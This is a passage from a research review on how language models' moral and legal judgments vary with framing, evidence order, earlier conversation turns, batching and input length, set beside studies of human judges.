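The two questions also differ in meaning, since an act can be permissible without being what someone should do. GPT-4o-mini's answers about the push fit this distinction, but it also kept answering "yes" about the lever when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers deserve little weight. The results for o3 are stranger because anything a person should do must be permissible, yet o3 answered 43% of the time that the user should push the man and only 9% of the time that pushing him was permissible. However, one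 prompt described the case and the other only named it, which may explain the gap.

GPT-4o never approved of the push under any wording. The same model can be extremely sensitive to wording in one case and unaffected by it in another.

The model's answers also changed when the wording stayed the same. The share of "yes" answers to the original lever question fell from 30% on March 5, 2026, to 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, which operate outside the model. Repeating a question on a single day can therefore underestimate how much the answers vary.

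### Which changes ought to matter?

It is often debatable whether a rewrite leaves the morally relevant facts unchanged. In one Reddit post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. Gemini replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," and three of the four models then switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. His actions were the same in both versions, but a man who says he did nothing wrong might be a little more overbearing than one who asks. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such switches may be reasonable. A remark like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way," by contrast, clearly adds a relevant fact.

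Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed 302 dilemmas in ways that psychologists expect to influence people. In each dilemma, someone could break a moral rule for a good purpose, such as killing a gang leader when that is the only way to save a group of hostages. One kind of change spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Another made the suffering more vivid, for example by adding the hostages' terrified screams. The third replaced the strangers with people close to the reader, so that the hostages became "your family".

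Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, with 60 answers per version spread over three question formats and both orders of the options. This averaged out much of the chance variation and position bias. Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule. They also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, and each person saw only one version of any dilemma. The table shows the average increase in rule-breaking choices, in percentage points. The models' figures come from the 108 dilemmas that had all three changes.

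| Change to the story | People | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 | 9.1 | 11.1 |
| Suffering made vivid | 10.5 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Strangers replaced by family or friends | 12.2 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

People seem to respond more strongly than models when the person in danger is a relative, while models seem to respond more strongly when the prompt states the benefits. The ranking of factors for people is uncertain, however, because the margins of error overlap. Sauter and Schirmer also told people to follow their gut feelings, which may have increased the influence of family and emotion.

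Spelling out the benefits should count as changing the case itself, not just its presentation. In the hostage case, the added words were "which could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang". The original didn't mention further crimes, so this new information might reasonably make a good judge more willing to kill the leader.

Moral theories disagree about whether family should matter. Many people think that parents have special duties to their children, while a strict utilitarian would count every hostage equally. Anyone who corrected for the family effect as a distortion would be assuming that the utilitarian is right, and so couldn't use the corrected verdicts to test utilitarianism. The dilemmas also asked what the reader would do, and a person might kill to save her own family while believing that this is no more permissible than killing to save strangers.

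Describing the hostages' screams comes closest to a pure framing effect, because anyone can infer that hostages are terrified. But readers might still learn from a vivid description how severe the suffering is.

Sauter and Schirmer left open how sensitive a model should be to such changes. They also didn't test morally irrelevant additions of similar length, which would have helped show how much of the shift came from the content of the added words.

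A good test includes both relevant and irrelevant changes. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by repeating familiar answers about trolleys. Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests, which try to make a model fail, as well as confirmatory ones. They also warn that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once and that reasonable people disagree about morality. A test of the hostage case would therefore have to state which view of family obligations it assumes.

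### Right once and right every time

Few moral dilemmas have a known correct answer, but *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on questions that do. Its 544 questions are easy and unrelated to ethics, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, and Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the versions in a family differ in wording, objects or layout.

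The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every version in a family correctly on every attempt, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to answer all four versions correctly. If it has a 97% chance of getting each one right, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right only 89% of the time. Models also fail at easy tasks less often in general than they do on this exam, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the models may be more consistent on written cases.

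The arithmetic still matters for testing moral principles, since a principle often depends on several verdicts. Testing the Doctrine of Double Effect, for instance, requires reliable verdicts on both the switch and footbridge cases.

### Would people do better on the same stories?

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, found that models generally did better than non-experts on ready-made moral cases, but several did worse than people when the cases included irrelevant details. These results measure how well a judge finds the relevant facts, and don't show whether models or people would change their verdicts more if a case were reworded.

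Neither van Nuenen and Sachdeva nor Himmelreich tested people. The closest human evidence on narrators comes from Horvath and Wiegmann, who found that changing a story's perspective had no effect on philosophers or laypeople. People look steadier than the models in this comparison, but Horvath and Wiegmann compared groups, which shows only the net change. When Gemini retold the Reddit posts, about 8% of the models' verdicts switched toward blaming the narrator and about 5% switched the other way, so a comparison of totals would have shown a shift of less than 3 percentage points.

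The 47-point gap between philosophers' choices in the two versions of the rescue gamble is also a net change, and is far larger. GPT-4o's jump from 14% to 99% on the lever question is even larger, though most of it came from refusals, which experiments on people often don't allow.

Researchers could give the same people both versions of a story, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did, but a person might remember her first verdict and repeat it to be consistent. A model that sees each version in a fresh session can't do this because it has no access to its first verdict.

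## Do earlier cases and evidence order shift a model's later verdicts?

People often ask a model several questions in the same conversation, so its earlier verdicts can influence later ones. Even in a new conversation, the order of the facts within a case can affect its verdict.

Psychologists who study people distinguish order effects within a scenario from the "transfer effect", in which people judge one scenario by a principle that an earlier one brought to mind (*Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*). Transfer research mostly uses trolley cases. For language models, the most careful experiment tests the order of the facts within a single case.

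### Evidence of guilt first or last

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 a task that Wojciechowski and colleagues had earlier given to 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defense attorneys and laypeople. The task uses simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each case states the charges, then presents a block of evidence that suggests guilt and a block that suggests innocence, in either order. The participant or model then rates the probability that the defendant committed the crime, from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty).

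In about half of the trials, the judge also gave an interim rating after the first block. Each model completed 720 trials, every one in a fresh session, to match the 715 final ratings from people. The table shows the average final ratings.

| Judge | Interim rating? | Guilt evidence first | Guilt evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
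| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the evidence that came last. Without an interim rating, moving the evidence of guilt to the end raised the average rating by 0.84 points for people, 1.23 for GPT-4o and 0.23 for GPT-5.2.

These three numbers are rough, because the six cases differ a lot and the number of trials of each case in each condition was left to chance. The gap between GPT-4o and people is about the size of its standard error, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is more susceptible. GPT-5.2's 0.23 is no larger than its standard error. But when Bessis and colleagues analyzed trials with and without interim ratings together and adjusted for the case, GPT-5.2 clearly showed an order effect, though a much smaller one than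 GPT-4o or people.

A rational judge would reach the same verdict whatever order the evidence came in. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1, the incriminating evidence multiplies them by 4, and the exonerating evidence halves them. The odds end at 2 to 1, a 67% chance of guilt, in either order. If the weight of one piece of evidence depends on the other, the calculation is more complicated, but the order still doesn't change the result.

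However, a reader might reasonably take order as a hint. Bessis and colleagues suggest that writers often save their conclusion or strongest evidence for the end, and a model trained on human writing could have learned that pattern. In this experiment, a program chose the order at random, so the hint would be worthless, but the prompt did not include that information.

The comparison with people isn't exact either. The people read Polish, while the models read an English translation. Each person also judged about six cases in a row, so earlier cases could have influenced their later ratings, while the models started afresh every time. The question was whether the defendant did it, not whether the act was wrong. If the order of the evidence changes what a judge believes happened, it will often change their moral verdict too, but the study didn't test this.

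*Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning* (2025) estimated how much each reviewer's score counted toward the overall assessment of 50 scientific papers. The first review had a weight of 0.255 for GPT-4o and 0.193 for human committees. So a researcher can't correct for evidence order by assuming that every model gives too much weight to the evidence that comes last.

### A rating halfway through

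Asking for an interim rating changed the final ratings, even though it added no evidence. It increased the influence of the most recent evidence for people. Their final ratings fell by 0.54 when the exonerating evidence came last and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating evidence came last.

GPT-4o's ratings rose in both orders, by 0.70 when the evidence of guilt came first and by 1.27 when it came last. GPT-5.2's ratings hardly changed when the evidence of guilt came first and rose by 0.33 when it came last. The averages for people and for GPT-4o crossed the midpoint of the scale (5.5) only when there was an interim rating and the evidence of guilt came last.

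Bessis and colleagues mention that a model might anchor on its own earlier rating. That would explain GPT-4o's behavior in only one of the two cases. After reading the evidence of guilt, the model presumably gives a high interim rating, which could pull the final one up. After reading the exonerating evidence, it presumably gives a low one, which should pull the final rating down, yet the final rating rose most in this case. Perhaps any extra exchange about guilt raises GPT-4o's final rating. Bessis and colleagues propose checking this by asking a neutral question at the halfway point instead.

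### Telling the model to be careful

They also tried three changes to the instructions. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and the third added that it should be prepared to justify its rating with details from the case.

The instruction to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth, while the expert role and the demand for a justification made no reliable difference. For GPT-5.2, neither the expert role nor the instruction to reason carefully changed the order effect, and the demand for a justification increased it by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it. The expert role and the demand for a justification also made GPT-5.2 more sensitive to the interim rating. None of the instructions eliminated the order effect in either model.

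This resembles what happened when Schwitzgebel and Cushman told philosophers to reflect. But the models had to answer with only a number, and Bessis and colleagues avoided prompts that make a model write out its reasoning. Telling a model to think carefully may do little if it can't write out its reasoning before it answers. Huang found that reasoning before answering removed some biases in yes-or-no verdicts, but nobody has checked whether it would do the same for these criminal cases.

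### Order effects that people didn't show

Cao and colleagues (2019) found that people are inconsistent about using gender to guess who is a doctor. When told that either a man or a woman is the doctor at a hospital, people say the man is more likely to be the doctor. But they condemn a "Person X" who hears that a man and a woman have each performed surgery and says the man is more likely to be the doctor. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave the same tasks to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found a stronger version of the same inconsistency.

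Vitali and Banaji also found order effects in a pilot study, in which models and people rated Person X's remarks about butchers, firefighters and construction workers for qualities such as fairness. The models' ratings shifted depending on whether the man or the woman came first in the story, but people's didn't. These ratings are close to moral verdicts, so the result is evidence that models can be less steady than people. Order may not be the only cause, though. In a later version of the task, Vitali and Banaji reversed the man and the woman and also changed Person X's claim from "the man is more likely" to "the woman is less likely". If the pilot did this too, the wording could be responsible for the shift.

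In the main study, models gave probabilities for whether the man or the woman at an airline was the pilot, before and after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control. They also estimated how often pilots and flight attendants in general speak to air traffic control. Asking that question first changed the models' other estimates but not people's.

Order also affected people's estimates in a similar task about a doctor and a nurse (*r* = 0.33), but less consistently than GPT-4o's (0.54) or Claude's (0.74). This *r* measures how consistently the answers in one order exceed those in the other, not the size of the difference. When Claude answered the general question first, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%. In the other order, the median was 95%. This shift of about five points produced a very large *r* because Claude's answers varied so little. People's answers vary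 more, so a shift of that size can produce a smaller *r*.

The shift in Claude's estimates was arguably an improvement. The models almost always said that no nurses perform surgery. If that were true, anyone who performed surgery would have to be the doctor, and the right answer would be 100%. Stating the premise first seems to have helped Claude draw the conclusion. An earlier question can therefore change an answer without making it worse. Horne and Livengood would call Claude's shift an updating effect.

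### One long conversation or many short ones

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested whether models' moral verdicts change when they judge many cases in one conversation. They asked 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has drunk heavily, taken drugs, smoked or eaten badly. The models rated how responsible this patient was for the behavior, for the disease and for going without the transplant. In other versions, they chose who should get the kidney.

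In the main experiment, a model worked through all the versions in one conversation, as people in the original study had done in one sitting. Hosseini and colleagues then repeated the experiment, asking each question in a fresh session. Ratings changed by an average of 0.44 points on the five-point scale and 0.56 on the seven-point scale, but some rose and others fell, so there was little overall drift. The largest consistent change was in ratings of responsibility for the behavior, which averaged about 4.4 in the long conversation and 4.0 in fresh sessions.

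The choice of patient changed more noticeably. Models chose to decide at random 83% of the time in the long conversation and 64% of the time in fresh sessions. Hosseini and colleagues note that their main conclusions hold either way, since random choice remained the most common answer. But the 19-point change is as large as many of the order effects found in philosophers, and it would matter to someone using the verdicts to test a principle about desert.

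The long version of the conversation included earlier patients, earlier questions about the same patient and the model's own earlier answers, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. Hosseini and colleagues didn't compare different orders of the cases, so their result is evidence of carry-over but doesn't measure the effect of case order.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) isolated the influence of earlier verdicts more directly. In it, 12 models judged whether computer code was ready to use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. The models saw each item either alone or after 5 to 50 exchanges in which about 90% of the answers were "yes" or about 90% were "no".

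The history shifted the new verdict toward the more common answer by about five percentage points on average. On items where the model's answers varied even without a history, the effect was about twice as large as on the rest. Five earlier exchanges had as much influence as fifty, and their position in the conversation made no difference. Mostly negative histories had about one and a half times the effect of mostly positive ones.

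The judgments about forum comments are the closest to moral verdicts, and the effect on them was small (*d* = 0.12) and uncertain. Temkit couldn't classify 7% of the answers across all the judgments. Under the least favorable assumption about those answers, the overall effect would shrink from *d* = 0.17 to 0.025, although the unclassified answers are unlikely to have been so one-sided.

Temkit built the histories from clearly good and clearly bad items, so a run of "no" answers about comments presumably meant a run of nasty comments. The models became readier to object after such a run, whereas people often judge a bad act less harshly after reading about a worse one, as *Think Before You Lie* (2026) notes. The models' shift is more like the way people judge the switch case more severely after reading the footbridge case.

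### How one word carries over

An earlier case could influence a later verdict because the model has read about it or has already given a verdict on it. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied the second possibility in 22 models with downloadable weights. He asked pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He wrote the first answer himself, as though the model had given it, and measured how the probability of a "yes" to the second question changed when he switched the first answer from "Yes" to "No". Only that token differed between the two conversations, so nothing else could have caused the change.

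A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers. Armstrong found that answering "yes" rather than "no" shifts these numbers in a direction that is partly the same for every topic. When he removed the variation along that direction, at most 17% of the first answer's influence remained in any model. Removing a random direction left most of that influence in place.

A "yes" made the next "yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others, and the models differed in how they responded to the shift. The result means that a verdict can affect the next one in a way that has little to do with the content of the first story. It doesn't show that a "no" about the footbridge makes a "no" about the switch more likely, because the questions were mostly factual.

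### The Clinton–Gore pattern

In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) looked for a peculiar regularity of human order effects in a language model. Kang's example is a September 1997 Gallup poll that asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy, with half of them answering about Clinton first.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
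|---|---|---|
| Clinton honest | 50% | 57% |
| Gore honest | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved toward the other's when his name came second. But the share of people who called one man honest and the other not was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%. This pattern is called the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because researchers derived it from the mathematics of quantum measurement. Wang and colleagues found that it held closely across 72 data sets, most of them from national surveys.

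The rule doesn't require anything quantum in the brain. Suppose that people repeat their first answer with probability *r* and otherwise answer the second question independently. If *a* and *b* are the chances of a "yes" to each question when it comes first, then

chance that the answers differ = (1 − *r*)[*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

Swapping *a* and *b* leaves this unchanged, so the equality holds exactly even though order affects the answers. This simple model doesn't fit surveys of people in other respects, but it shows that we can't infer from the equality how a judge arrives at its answers or that the judge is free of order effects.

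Kang tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small model from Alibaba, on 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old surveys. Kang read the model's probabilities for each answer to the first question directly instead of sampling answers. Kang then wrote each possible answer into the conversation in turn and read the probabilities for the second question.

The equality failed for 13 pairs and held for five, but these results don't mean much. On 17 of the 18 pairs, the model put more than 99% of the probability on one answer in most measurements. It was almost as certain when Kang told it to answer as a survey respondent. Thirteen pairs used the labels "A" and "B", and swapping the labels changed whether the equality held for four of them. In one pair, averaged over both labelings, the model answered "yes" to both questions 39% of the time in one order and never in the other. Its two answers always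 matched, so it satisfied the equality perfectly despite a large order effect.

Small influences are hard to detect when a model is nearly certain of its verdict. Suppose an earlier case lowers the log-odds of "permissible" by 1.2. A model that was evenly split will now choose "permissible" 23% of the time, but one that started at 99.9% will still choose it 99.7% of the time. A test that records only yes-or-no answers would miss the effect on the nearly certain model unless the influence was strong enough to flip its answer.

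Kang makes no claim about other models, and the one tested is unusual. Armstrong pushed the same model's internal state toward "yes" and found that this made a "yes" answer less likely on 96% of the questions that followed, a far higher share than in the other models he compared. Changing only the general instructions reversed how the model responded to its own earlier answer.

### The trolley experiment that nobody has run

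No published experiment seems to have given language models the switch and footbridge cases in both orders and compared the verdicts. Himmelreich used both cases but varied only the wording and the order of "yes" and "no". *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that models applied the same moral theory inconsistently to closely related cases up to 78% of the time, but it asked about each case in a separate prompt. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) had models pick the worse of two wrongs and presented every pair in both orders, which tests the effect of the options' position. According to the paper, it is unsettled whether presentation affects models more than people.

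For *The Staircase of Ethics*, Wu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,302 dilemmas that unfold in five steps. They showed models each step alone, after the earlier steps, or together with all the others. The models tended to stick rigidly to one principle when they saw all five steps at once, and to favor care for others when they saw each step alone. But every dilemma gets worse from step to step and the steps never appear in reverse order, so a different choice at step five may be a response to the higher stakes rather than to the earlier steps.

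*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes the usual experiment on people, in which each person decides two similar dilemmas in random order. A version for models could separate several possible causes of an order effect.

| What comes first in the conversation | What the model then rates | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Switch or footbridge | The baseline |
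| An unrelated story of the same length, with a rating | Switch or footbridge | The effect of any earlier exchange |
| The other case, with the model's own rating | Switch or footbridge | The case-order effect |
| The other case, with a rating that the researcher wrote | Switch or footbridge | The effect of the earlier verdict itself |
| Both cases, in either order, with no rating | Both cases | The effect of order when the information is the same |

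The last row would address Horne and Livengood's objection that a judge may learn something from the earlier case. If a model reads both stories before rating either, and its ratings still depend on which came first, such learning can't explain the order effect.

The ratings should be on a scale, such as Schwitzgebel and Cushman's seven-point scale. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found that all five frontier models judged pulling the lever permissible, so a yes-or-no question could have the same problem as Kang's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave that verdict with a confidence of only 3 out of 5, so a graded rating could still shift.

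Researchers would also need many paraphrases of each case. Asking about one wording 10,000 times measures the order effect precisely for that wording but doesn't show how much the effect varies between wordings. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With *n* paraphrases, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√*n*, or 0.05 points for 100 paraphrases. That would be precise enough to detect either shift that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in people, which was one point for the switch case and 0.3 points for the push case.

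Some of the pairs should be new, because models' training data includes a great deal about trolley problems, including articles on how order affects people's verdicts. A model might repeat a familiar answer or even imitate the human pattern. New stories with the same structure, in which one person dies either as a means or as a side effect, would show whether a model's verdicts are also steady outside the famous examples. People would have to judge the new stories too, because the existing human figures come from particular wordings, which might have affected people's verdicts more or less than other wordings would.

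## Does a model's judgment get worse as the material before it grows?

A relevant fact may not affect a model's verdict, even when the hundred moral cases it is judging all fit in its context window. The fact's influence depends on a calculation called attention, which weights it relative to everything else in the window.

### Sharing out a fixed total

A model updates its list of numbers for each token repeatedly, in a series of stages called layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from the text so far. The model scores how relevant each token is to the one it is working on, then turns the scores into shares. It uses the same formula that turns scores into probabilities at a temperature of 1:

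*share of token j = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)*

Here *zⱼ* is the score of token *j*, and the sum covers every token the model can draw on. The model then combines the information from these tokens in proportion to their shares. The shares add up to 1, so any share a new token gets is taken from the others.

Suppose that one token carries the decisive fact in a case and scores 8 units above all the others, which score the same. In a text of *n* tokens, its share is

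*e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1)*

Since *e⁸* is about 2,981, the decisive token gets 75% of the total among 1,000 tokens but only 3% among 100,000.

Similar material dilutes attention to a fact much faster than unrelated material does. If the 1,000 tokens contain twenty trolley cases, and each case has a token that scores 8, then each of those tokens gets about 5% of the attention. It would take about 60,000 tokens of unrelated text to reduce the decisive token's share that far. A model comparing moral cases would usually have similar ones in its context window.

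Real models are less fragile than this. Each layer has many sets of attention scores, called heads, and one head can concentrate on a fact that the others miss. Later layers can build on what earlier ones have picked out. Training can also widen the gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens. To keep its 75% among 100,000 tokens, the decisive token needs a lead of 12.6 units instead of 8, so a text a hundred times as long requires a lead only about one and a half times as large. Training can therefore counteract dilution, but only testing the models can show how well it has done so.

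### Why the beginning and the end have an advantage

When a model processes a token, it can use only that token and the ones before it. This restriction, called causal masking, gives early text an advantage that grows with each layer. If three tokens always divide their attention equally among the tokens available to them, then after one layer the third token contains equal parts of all three. The second token now contains some of the first, so after another layer the third token is 61% first token, 28% second and 11% itself. After three layers, the first token's share is 79%.

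Wu, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that in a simplified network this process continues until the first token accounts for practically everything, whatever the text is about. Real models also have residual connections, which carry a token's own information past the attention step. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues included these connections in their analysis in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) and found that this collapse onto the first token is not inevitable.

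Position encoding gives the model information about the distance between tokens. Common versions tend to lower the attention scores of distant tokens, which favors recent text. Combined with the bias toward early text, this can leave the middle of a long input with the least influence.

The theories differ on how much of this comes from training. Wu and colleagues trained small networks and found a dip in the middle when the answers in the training data were at the beginning or the end, but not when they were spread evenly. Herasimchyk and colleagues derive a similar dip from the architecture alone. Both causes may affect large models, since people often put their main points in an introduction or conclusion.

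The dip became well known through *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and his colleagues. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), they placed a document containing the answer to a question at different positions among other documents. Accuracy was best when the document was near the beginning or the end and worst when it was in the middle, and none of the models tested used every position equally well. *HELMET* (2024) found a different pattern with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the start.

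### Finding one fact and using many

Leading models have since become very good at finding a single fact. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The commercial models scored close to the maximum on recall tasks even with 512,000 tokens of input, roughly the length of four novels. An average that high leaves little room for a large drop in accuracy on facts in the middle of the input.

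Weaker models still lose accuracy as the input grows. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on inputs of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss was 10.4 percentage points, three older Llama models lost more than 25, and one model lost nothing. Much of the decline came from made-up answers, as most models answered more questions about things that weren't in the documents. A model with this fault could base a moral verdict on a fact that wasn't in the case.

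Testing a moral principle requires more than recall. Yen and colleagues also measured state tracking (following a long series of changes) and pattern learning (working out a rule from many examples). One of their pattern-learning tasks resembles the search for a moral principle. An imaginary conference chair ranks papers by hidden preferences about qualities such as novelty and soundness, and the model reads past rankings and has to rank new papers as the chair would.

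Some models improved at first as the input grew, but most then got worse, even though more examples should make such a task easier. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, scores on state tracking and pattern learning fell by as much as 80%, while recall stayed fairly steady. In one market-forecasting task, the open model GPT-OSS-120B generalized from two examples in which the answer matched the last number, and ignored the rest of the input.

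Some of the failures are partly due to the test's rules. At 512,000 tokens, the commercial models often did no better than simple guessing strategies at tracking balls under cups or coins moved between piles. But Yen and colleagues had told them not to use code, and a short program would solve both puzzles. Code wouldn't help in the same way with moral cases, because nobody can write a program that works out which principle fits a case.

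In other measurements too, length does the most harm when the task is hard. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's own figures for GraphWalks, a test in which a model traces connections through a network described in a long list. Between 256,000 and a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 to 79.4 out of 100, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On an easier part of the test, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept its synthetic tasks at 128,000 tokens and raised the difficulty. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on the easier versions, but their scores collapsed on the harder ones.

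Whether reasoning before answering helps is less clear. *ATLAS* (2026), which covered 26 models and up to a million tokens, found that reasoning models scored higher on short inputs and declined less as inputs grew. Yen and colleagues found that some reasoning models did worse than the base models they were built from, often because they tried to write out every step and reached the token limit. Doubling that limit from 16,000 to 32,000 brought no further gain.

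A trolley case takes about 200 tokens, so a hundred of them come to about 20,000. Current models can find any fact in a text of that length. Ten thousand cases would come to two million tokens, more than Mythos 5 can take in at once. Well before that point, a model might be able to quote any case correctly but miss the pattern across them.

### Long conversations

Models seem to do worse in conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave 15 models six kinds of task, either in one complete message or in pieces over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the information came in pieces. The models lost some ability, but most of the drop came from lower reliability, and they didn't recover after making a mistake.

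The decline has more to do with how a case unfolds than with how long it is. Models often commit to an answer before they have the whole problem. If someone describes a quarrel across several messages, a model might give a verdict after the first, and later facts would then have to overcome it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the decline to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and they reduced the decline with a method aimed at that gap. On either explanation, a researcher can avoid the problem by putting the whole case in one message, but people asking for advice rarely do that.

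In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) isolated the effect of a model's own earlier replies. The models received 48 math problems, each split across several messages, with either the full conversation or only the user's messages in the context window. Keeping the replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 90% to 69% and Mistral-7B's from 35% to 6%. Llama-4 Scout's rate fell from 96% to 85%, which could be chance.

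In a second experiment, Şenol had models answer a question at every turn of 100-turn conversations about things like budgets and warehouse stock. The questions stayed equally difficult throughout, but accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When an accurate summary of the current state replaced the history, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher. The models were old or small (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), so the size of the drop may not carry over to current models.

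The collapse was also hard to detect without the right answers to compare against. The models' reasoning remained almost as free of contradictions as before. GPT-4o-mini, the only model with complete data on repeated answers, still mostly gave the same answer each time, and the wording of its answers became more alike. Researchers often have only consistency to go on in moral cases, and here it would have led them to think nothing was wrong.

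Instructions can also lose influence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suspected that the instructions received less attention as the conversation grew, much as the decisive token does in the arithmetic above. If that is right, an instruction to judge impartially could lose influence over a long conversation, even if every case in it is short.

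### Judging many cases in one prompt

People who use models to label large numbers of texts often put many in one prompt because it's cheaper. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues recommend this in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026). They had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets that experts had already coded. Six stayed within two percentage points of their usual accuracy with as many as 100 tweets in a prompt.

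A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its verdicts change. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no judgments about 100 comments and gets 30 wrong when it sees them one at a time and 30 wrong when it sees them together. No verdicts have changed if it gets the same 30 wrong both times, but 60 have changed if the two sets of errors don't overlap.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured how often models changed their judgment of a text when it was batched with different texts. They gave five small open models three sets of 2,000 texts, in random batches of 25. The models judged whether online comments were insulting or worse, whether students' short answers were correct, and how many stars a reviewer had given. Xie and Alanwar then shuffled the texts into new batches and asked again. For comparison, they kept the batches the same and made trivial changes to the prompt,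 such as rewording the instruction. The table gives the share of yes-or-no decisions that changed, from the least affected model to the most affected.

| Task | New random batch | Trivial change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful comments | 13.0–16.2% | 4.4–6.5% |
| Students' answers | 10.7–21.7% | 4.2–8.4% |
| Star ratings | 2.9–3.9% | 1.3–2.2% |

Of the three tasks, judging whether a comment is harmful is the closest to a moral verdict. Overall accuracy on this task hardly changed, but at least one in eight decisions depended on the batch. Four larger open models did better on the first two tasks but still changed 6 to 15% of their decisions. Star ratings were steadier because the right answer was usually obvious.

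Batching also changed how often comments were flagged overall. Gemma-4, one of the small models, flagged 49% of the comments when it saw them alone and 31% when it saw them in batches. A researcher who looked only at the batched verdicts would think this model much more tolerant of insults than it is when it judges each comment alone.

Most of the changes came from the order of the texts and each text's place in the list. The choice of other texts in the batch mattered less. Xie and Alanwar also stopped the models just before a verdict and swapped in material from another batch. Replacing the models' earlier verdicts changed 7 to 23% of decisions, and replacing the neighboring texts changed 9 to 26%. So a model that read all the cases before judging any of them could still be affected by their order.

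Even a weak influence can change many verdicts. Xie and Alanwar's statistical model assumes that half the cases fall on each side of the cutoff. If the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in the underlying scores, it reverses 4.5% of the decisions. At 10%, it reverses 14.4%. As in Huang's experiment, close calls change most often.

A similar problem arises when a model judges many cases in one long session. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students. The model graded each report separately, then graded all of them in one continuous session in alphabetical order and in another in reverse order. Keeping the session history clearly changed the grades, and the rankings from the two sessions agreed less with each other than rankings from repeated separate gradings did.

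Zhou and colleagues also say that separate grading agreed better with the human graders. When the model graded reports separately, its bottom fifth included about 42% of those that people had graded lowest, compared with 33% and 25% in the two sessions. This is thin evidence, because the percentages fit counts of only five, four and three reports out of twelve.

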